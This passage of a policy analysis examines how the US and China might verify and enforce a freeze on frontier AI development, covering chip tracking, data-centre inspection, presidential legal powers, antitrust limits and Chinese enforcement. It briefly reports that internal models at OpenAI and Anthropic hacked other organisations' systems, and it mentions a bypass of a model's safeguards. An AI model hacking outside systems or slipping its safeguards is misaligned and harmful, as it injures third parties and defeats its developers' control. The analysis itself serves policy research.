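The most direct way to stop the window from shrinking is to freeze the number of chips as well. This would be a larger sacrifice for the United States, which is building more, and would hurt companies that want chips to serve customers. In a short freeze, the countries could keep new chips in sealed storage, where inspectors would only have to count them.

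The researcher Tom Davidson has proposed a longer-term version that would limit new computing capacity but let companies keep improving their algorithms. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a reasonable alternative to his own plan. Kokotajlo prefers to let compute grow because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because extra chips would let companies use safer methods that need, say, ten times as much computing power.

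His group set out that plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in July 2026, as a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the plan, called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until 2035, hold it at the level of top human experts, and allow superintelligence in 2040. The group puts the chance of something like this happening at 5–20%.

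The deal begins with advanced chips. Only a few companies design them and a few factories make them, so both governments would send inspectors there and allow sales only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side could inspect. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the plan, gives the group's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

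AI companies would also have to publish their training methods and the activity of their research computers, though customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo argues that a company inspected once a month has a month to misbehave between visits, whereas rival companies and foreign governments could read published logs immediately. This would make monitoring faster and probably cheaper, both of which lengthen a freeze in Gan's game.

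But open research would also let the follower catch up, as the plan intends, and a freeze between equals is more fragile. A country that starts level with its rival takes the lead as soon as it cheats, so how long the freeze stays safe depends on how large a lead a breakout requires. Gan finds that cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a breakout succeeds after 12 months' worth of normal progress, and until month 22.8 if the cheater has to get from the bottom of the capability scale to the top. Both are well short of the 60 months that Plan A's halt is supposed to last.

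Kokotajlo worries that if the countries were a year from superintelligence in 2029 and the deal failed in 2033, the extra chips might let them get there in a month. The plan would therefore let each country disable the data centres that the other builds after the deal. New chips could need a regular code from the rival government to keep working. Under the plan, the United States could also build data centres in Mongolia and China could build them in Canada, so that each country's were close enough for the other to seize. The owner would probably destroy its chips first. If this worked, both sides would return to roughly the compute they had when they signed, and they would again have more time to respond.

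A government might not dare to use this power, because its rival would respond by disabling the government's own new data centres, and much of its economy might depend on them by then. Kokotajlo accepts this. He wants the damage to be great enough that nobody disables chips over a trade dispute, but not so great that a government would tolerate a race to superintelligence to avoid that damage. He concedes that a country with a plausible but mistaken safety argument might be allowed to go ahead. The host countries would also have to agree, and they would gain power over the chips on their territory.

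The 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss are another weakness. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a secret project with that much compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But Gan's equation for the follower suggests that the project could reach the frozen American frontier in about two years if China has a ninth of American compute, hides 1.5% of its chips, adds no more and copies American work as quickly as Gan assumes. Reaching the frontier would not give China a decisive advantage, but it would still matter because a five-year halt would have about three years left.

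Kokotajlo thinks legal projects should be able to speed up if they need to stay ahead of a secret one, and a complete freeze would prevent that. He also points out that if a small secret project could build superintelligence in two years, then without a deal the largest companies could probably build it in months. This second point is a good reason not to reject an agreement just because it would miss some chips, but those chips could still be dangerous.

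### What inspectors could check now

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware and, with a serious effort, rules for data centres within a few years. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment for Plan A will take one or two years to develop. Its author supports this work and has recommended grants to organisations doing it.

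Inspectors mainly need to tell whether a data centre is serving customers or training a better model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network cables record what goes into and out of the servers. The operator commits to its records before inspectors choose a random sample. The inspectors then rerun the sampled computations on isolated machines to see whether the declared model gives the same results. The isolation is meant to stop private information from leaking to the rival government.

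So far, developers have tried this only on a small scale. In mid-2026 the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat the checks. *Fides*, an open-source project that tests part of the same design, reports that Amodo rated much of the necessary engineering as not started or not on track. One or two years is therefore a plausible target for a well-funded programme, but governments shouldn't count on having the equipment by then.

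Until it is ready, a freeze would have to rely on cruder checks:

| Question | How inspectors could check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Is a country building large new data centres? | Satellite images | Now |
| Where are new chips going? | Inspectors at factories, and sales records | Soon after an agreement |
| Have companies disconnected the fast links that normally carry training data between server racks? | Inspection of the cables | Within a year |
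| Are servers sending only as much data as customer service needs? | Simple devices that limit and measure traffic | Within a year |
| Are servers running only the declared model? | Rerunning a sample of their work | Perhaps within a year in a rough form |

Satellites can show when official accounts are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found differences between what companies had announced and what they were building, including at a site in Memphis, Tennessee. But satellites can't show what the chips inside a building are doing.

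The estimates for cables, traffic and rerunning work come from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, whose author doubts that the current prototypes would slow training much. Stricter versions, such as wiping the servers' memory every few minutes or accounting for more than 95% of the computing work, could probably give governments at least a year to develop more reliable checks built into the chips. The author was at first unsure whether anyone could prepare these stricter measures at short notice, but later became more optimistic. The estimate of at least a year does not apply if AI systems are already inventing new training methods quickly.

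Crude checks work best early in a freeze, because the response window is longest then. By Gan's figures, the countries need about 40% more monitoring after one year than at the start, and twice as much after two. Countries that start with cables and satellites therefore have to improve their inspections quickly just to keep the freeze as safe as it was.

### Chips that nobody can account for

As Kokotajlo warned, smuggled chips could keep China from proving it had stopped. Suppose sales records and intelligence suggest there are a million advanced chips in China, but Chinese officials can show inspectors only 950,000. The other 50,000 might be broken, resold, hidden by companies that bought them illegally, or in a secret government project, and Washington could not tell which. The missing chips would be 5% of the total, more than three times the share that Plan A expects inspectors to miss.

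Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that, for a deal, it matters more that Beijing knows where China's chips are than that Washington does. If both governments know where their own chips are and want an agreement, they can show them to each other.

China could make a later freeze easier by starting a national register of chips before talks begin. It would probably have to promise not to punish owners who declared smuggled chips. Owners would also fear that the United States might use the register to cut off their suppliers, so the US government might have to offer some protection. That would weaken US export controls, at least for chips already in China.

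### How a freeze should end

A fixed end date can keep a freeze safe even when inspections are poor, because the follower cannot get ahead by cheating if the freeze ends before it could catch up. On the compute figures, a six-month freeze would barely meet this condition. The follower could still close much of the gap, so the leader would have to check for secret progress before agreeing to an extension. Otherwise the follower could cheat a little in each period and eventually overtake. Each extension would also have to be shorter as compute grew.

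Negotiators would find few precedents for ending a longer agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none specifies when its purpose has been achieved and it should end. They mostly set out how a country can leave. The 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons, for example, lasted 15 years and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

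Finke recommends a five-year limit on the computing power used to train AI. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

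Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest-built major AI data centre took about that long. The withdrawal clause is meant for when a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and Finke would leave it out if no such country existed. Four months is far longer than the 49 hours' notice the Soviet Union gave in 1961. The notice period would help if a country left openly, but a country planning a secret breakout would not give notice.

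A fixed end date has drawbacks too. Finke warns that companies that expect the limit to end will prepare to expand as soon as it does. Tying the end to safety would track the danger better, but companies would try to pass whatever test the agreement used, even if passing it did not make their systems safe. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Finke and Plan A both propose relaxing limits gradually, which would reduce the advantage of being first to restart on a particular day.

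*Introducing Plan A* argues that an agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Treaties can break down, as the last one limiting American and Russian strategic weapons did when Russia suspended its part in 2023, three years before the treaty expired. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous systems on equipment small enough to hide. In Gan's example, a freeze stays safe for less than two years, because the example includes no way to undo the growth of compute and assumes that monitoring never gets cheaper. A short interim freeze could work without Plan A's most ambitious measures, but a five-year halt would probably need at least some of them. If governments could not agree on how to disable new data centres, they would have to limit how many chips each country could add.

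## Whether a government can hold its AI companies still

In February 1922 the US navy secretary halted work on 14 warships with one order, because the government was the shipyards' customer. In 1958 Eisenhower could suspend nuclear tests because a government agency built the weapons. Private companies develop the most capable American AI systems, mostly with investors' money, and no federal law clearly lets the president tell them to stop training. A president who promised China a pause would have to build it from powers that Congress wrote for other purposes:

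| Power | What it reaches | How fast it works | Main weakness in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Release to foreigners, and use by a company's foreign staff | Hours | Using a model remotely may not count as an export |
| Emergency economic powers | Dealings with foreign customers, investors and suppliers | Days | They exempt "informational materials" |
| Emergency powers over communications | Data centres, and so training | Days | Congress wrote them for radio equipment |
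| Defense Production Act | Possibly training, by redirecting chips | Days or weeks | Nobody has used it to stop an industry's work |
| Contract conditions | Training, but only by companies that accept them | Months for new rules, at once for a ban | A ban needs a documented reason |
| New legislation | Whatever Congress chooses | Months or years | Free speech and due process |

The government has so far used only export controls and contract bans to restrict an American AI developer, so the speeds given for other measures are rough estimates.

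### The order that switched off two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's most powerful models at the time. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

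The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

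The department cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might help foreign military intelligence services. The department used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Such letters are fairly routine for chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

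The order affected development only by keeping foreign researchers away from the models. It did not require Anthropic to stop training, and two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos. Under a longer ban, a company could continue development with American citizens and permanent residents, though it might lose many of its best people. Rozenshtein points out that a ban could also exclude researchers needed to fix the safety problem.

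The legal case for the order was weak in two places. First, the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it. Second, the regulation on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

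The department could answer that a user who distils a model extracts the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Under export rules, showing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an expert can laboriously work out the source code from it.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The department withdrew the controls within a few weeks, after a review with Anthropic described in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future challenger would also face a procedural obstacle,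 because the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for suing federal agencies.

The episode shows that Washington can take a model off the market in an evening if the company obeys. Export controls would be more useful for supporting a pause on development than for imposing one. Model weights fit the legal definition of technology better than remote access does, so the government could stop a company from sending its weights abroad to continue training there.

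### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions that involve foreign countries or their citizens. The emergency must come largely from abroad. A president could use the act to stop foreign sales or investment, but it would mostly not cover an American company training a model in Texas for its own use. The act also exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Harvard essay calls it an even weaker basis for the June order than export law. Courts have also become less willing to read the act broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs Trump had imposed under it.

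A section of the Communications Act of 1934 could apply directly to AI training. In a national emergency, it lets the president close or seize devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from a legal research institute, suggests this wording could arguably cover most data-centre computers. But the memo also says that no president has used the section and that one is unlikely to do so for AI.

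The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more promising. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, force a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. LawAI describes two ways to restrain AI with it. The government could allocate chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or it could order companies that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models. Either would affect what a company does before it releases anything.

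Nobody knows whether courts would allow this. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has barely used it since. Opponents would say that the act exists to increase production. The Mercatus Center argued this when President Joe Biden used the act to make AI companies report on their training. LawAI considers that a weak reading of the law, but making companies report is a much smaller step than making them stop.

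In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that an order is harder to defend the further it departs from priority access to an existing product. By that reasoning, an order to leave chips idle would be hard to defend. A government contract to use the same chips for safety research or military work would look more like ordinary use of the act.

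Refusing an order is a crime, so a company would probably obey under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which a judge can do within days. A pause that relied on the act could therefore start quickly but end before diplomats held their first meeting.

The act's main powers may also soon lapse. They were due to expire at the end of September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December, and in early September the president signed a stopgap funding law that runs to the same day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A committee voted 41 to 0 for a House bill that would renew the powers until 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would let the president use the priority powers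 only in a declared emergency or disaster. This limit would not prevent their use in a pause, since presidents can declare emergencies easily, but it suggests that Congress wants to narrow the act.

### What control of money can do

The government can also attach conditions to its own purchases. Courts usually accept such conditions if they are reasonably connected to economical and efficient procurement. LawAI thinks contracts could require safe development practices, or bar a company from releasing a large model until experts had certified it. A contract could also limit training. A company that disliked the terms could avoid them by giving up its federal business.

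Washington has a harsher version of this power. In February and March 2026 the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Such a ban could disrupt training, because AI companies rent chips from firms that also sell to the Pentagon, as Anthropic does from Amazon. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record justifying these actions as "slim". A documented safety reason that applied to every leading company would be easier to defend than a dispute with one of them.

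The best American precedent for stopping research by withholding funding comes from virology. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. The halt lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a system for reviewing proposals.

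The halt reached laboratories quickly because most of them depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten, partly because work on vaccines and animal models of disease needed similar experiments. AI safety researchers would ask for similar exemptions, since their work often requires making a model more capable or testing a dangerous one.

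The halt also did not bind privately funded or foreign laboratories, and its coverage depended heavily on the definition of the restricted research. A team at the University of North Carolina had begun a hybrid coronavirus study before the halt, and completed it after the NIH reviewed the study and let it continue. In 2016 the NIH also agreed that the halt did not cover hybrid bat coronaviruses planned under a grant that supported work in Wuhan. Even in 2025, when the president issued an order on such research, he had to ask officials for a plan to govern experiments without federal funding.

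A funding halt would affect AI much less, since the leading companies raise their own money. It would mainly stop university researchers, who have few of the chips needed for the most advanced models. But the virus halt lasted 38 months, longer than the nuclear moratorium, which suggests a narrow restriction can last if the government keeps its leverage over the people doing the work.

### What a new law would need to add

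*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that no federal agency can license AI models and that Congress would have to create the power. It recommends exempting licensing from the usual consultation on new regulations, because the rules would otherwise lag behind the technology. It also recommends that the law specify exactly when a company becomes entitled to a licence, because the government must follow a fair procedure to take away something a company is entitled to.

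Companies could argue that the First Amendment protects training a model as a form of expression. Courts accepted a similar argument about encryption software in the 1990s. LawAI thinks model weights are easier to restrict than source code, because weights tell a computer what to do and people cannot read them. Companies might also demand compensation for idle data centres. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. That ruling would help the government defend a temporary pause.

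The bills that Congress has considered mostly deal with the release of AI systems. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for export controls on remote use of American technology. A bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A company could obey both while training ever more capable models for its own use. Amodei's November outline would go further by limiting the speed of AI self-improvement.

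State laws do less. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will require much the same from January 2027. Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028. None of these laws authorises a general halt. A state that tried to impose one would also face federal opposition, because in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

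The larger obstacle in late 2026 is that the president does not want this power. In May, about three hours before the ceremony, Trump called off the signing of an order on reviewing models before release. He told reporters the order might "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Lawfare. On 2 June he signed an order that set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days, according to CEPA, a policy institute. Haug Partners, a law firm, thought it might have little effect on development unless companies saw enough benefit in taking part.

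The action against Anthropic ten days later gave companies a reason to cooperate. OpenAI then agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. Such informal pressure could slow releases almost at once, but it would be a poor basis for a promise to China, which could not read the rules or tell whether a company had broken them.

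### What companies can agree among themselves

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the signatories. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering making the accord binding.

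These commitments could help a later pause, because auditors already working inside the companies would be well placed to notice forbidden training. But the commitments don't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

If the same six companies agreed to stop training, they might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from conspiring to restrict trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could easily look like such a conspiracy. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. A company can still stop on its own, and all six can obey a government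 order without agreeing anything among themselves.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement approved by the president. LawAI mentions agreements to pause or pace the growth of training runs. The section is also one of the few parts of the act that do not expire.

Section 708 is slow to use. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and in 2020 the government needed until August to put a pandemic agreement on medical supplies into effect. A government that might want a pause should therefore prepare the agreement before talks begin. Section 708 also protects only companies that want to cooperate, so one company that refused to sign could keep training and put the others under pressure to leave the agreement.

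### The halts of July 2026

In July 2026, two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked other organisations' systems. Both paused training of their new models and largely restarted it once they had strengthened their internal safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The report gives no dates for either pause, but it came out in September, after the restart, so the pauses probably lasted no more than two or three months and may have been much shorter.

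The two halts show that companies can stop expensive work without being ordered to when the danger is their own and they know what to repair. Each company also decided for itself when the repair was good enough. A pause during talks with China would have to last until the diplomats finished, even if engineers had nothing left to fix. Neither company extended its halt into a longer pause, although Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" and OpenAI's chief scientist supported coordinated slowdowns if safety measures needed more time.

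A company that pauses alone for three months may lose customers to domestic competitors that don't, and it has no assurance that those competitors will use the time for safety. An order covering every leading American company would remove most of this competitive pressure, which is one reason a company might welcome a government pause that it would never begin by itself.

Investors and staff can also overrule managers who want to hold back. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and gave only a vague explanation. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. The dispute showed how little a board can do if its staff have somewhere else to go, although it was not about a pause. California does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor, so researchers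 at a paused company could move to an active one immediately. Many also own shares whose value depends on further progress.

**Debt on data centres** adds a cost for every month of waiting. Suppose a company has borrowed $20 billion at 8% interest to buy chips that will last five years. Interest and depreciation come to $5.6 billion a year, or about $470 million a month. If half the chips are normally used for capability research, then during a pause the company has to find another use for equipment that costs it more than $230 million a month.

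A company could rent out the chips that a pause leaves idle or use them to serve more customers, since a pause as defined here allows both. If only one company did this, it might lose very little. If every company did it at once, the extra supply would push prices down, and lenders who had counted on better models to attract more customers would begin to worry. The government could reduce the losses by buying computing time for safety research, but that would make the pause a large public expense.

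### Whether China could stop its companies

Chinese law has a similar gap. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI developers to meet content and security rules before offering many services to the public. The rules exempt research and development of systems that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they give regulators much clearer control over release than over training.

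In practice the Communist Party has far more power over a company than American officials do, and Chinese courts offer little protection against it. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which wiped out most of a large industry. If Xi ordered a stop to AI training, the leading laboratories would very probably obey.

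Enforcing a slowdown everywhere would be harder. China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a useful comparison because mining also uses many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Cambridge University estimates show China's measured share of the world's mining falling to almost nothing that summer, then returning to about a fifth by January 2022. Miners had apparently continued in secret. A cluster for training an advanced model is harder to hide than scattered mining machines, since its chips need fast connections to each other. But Beijing may lose track of smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad, and local officials who have invested in a company may not look hard for violations.

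The Chinese government might also want to exempt its own laboratories, but a halt at private ones would reassure Washington only if military and state laboratories stopped as well. American companies that disagreed with a pause would sue or talk to reporters, so China would learn a lot about how well the pause was working. The United States could expect to learn much less from China in this way. Although Beijing is better able to impose a halt, it is less able to prove that it has done so, and American negotiators therefore have reason to care more about inspecting data centres than about Chinese regulations.

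Beijing has asked the same question about Washington. Before the September dialogue, the state broadcaster CCTV demanded in a post that the United States first show that any rules would work equally well against its own companies, including through third-party audits. The Center for American Progress says this has mostly happened already, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and the Illinois audits. That overstates the progress, because the audits do not begin until 2028 and neither example restricts training. The June order against Anthropic is better evidence that Washington can control a company, but it was withdrawn within weeks, which shows how quickly such control can end.

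Neither government can recall open-weight models that companies have already released. After Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, anyone with suitable computers could copy the model and train it further. Xi has promoted openness in AI while insisting that AI remain under human control, which some experts took as a hint that China might restrict future releases. Such a restriction would slow further diffusion but would not affect existing copies.

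American policy currently makes the problem worse. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from its review system, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do. CEPA writes that Chinese competitors gained ground while Anthropic's models were off the market. If a pause applied only to companies that build frontier models from scratch, another American company could take the best Chinese open-weight model and improve it. Few organisations have enough chips to train such a model past the frontier, so a rule for large data centres could cover most of them if it applied to further training of existing models as well as to training new ones.
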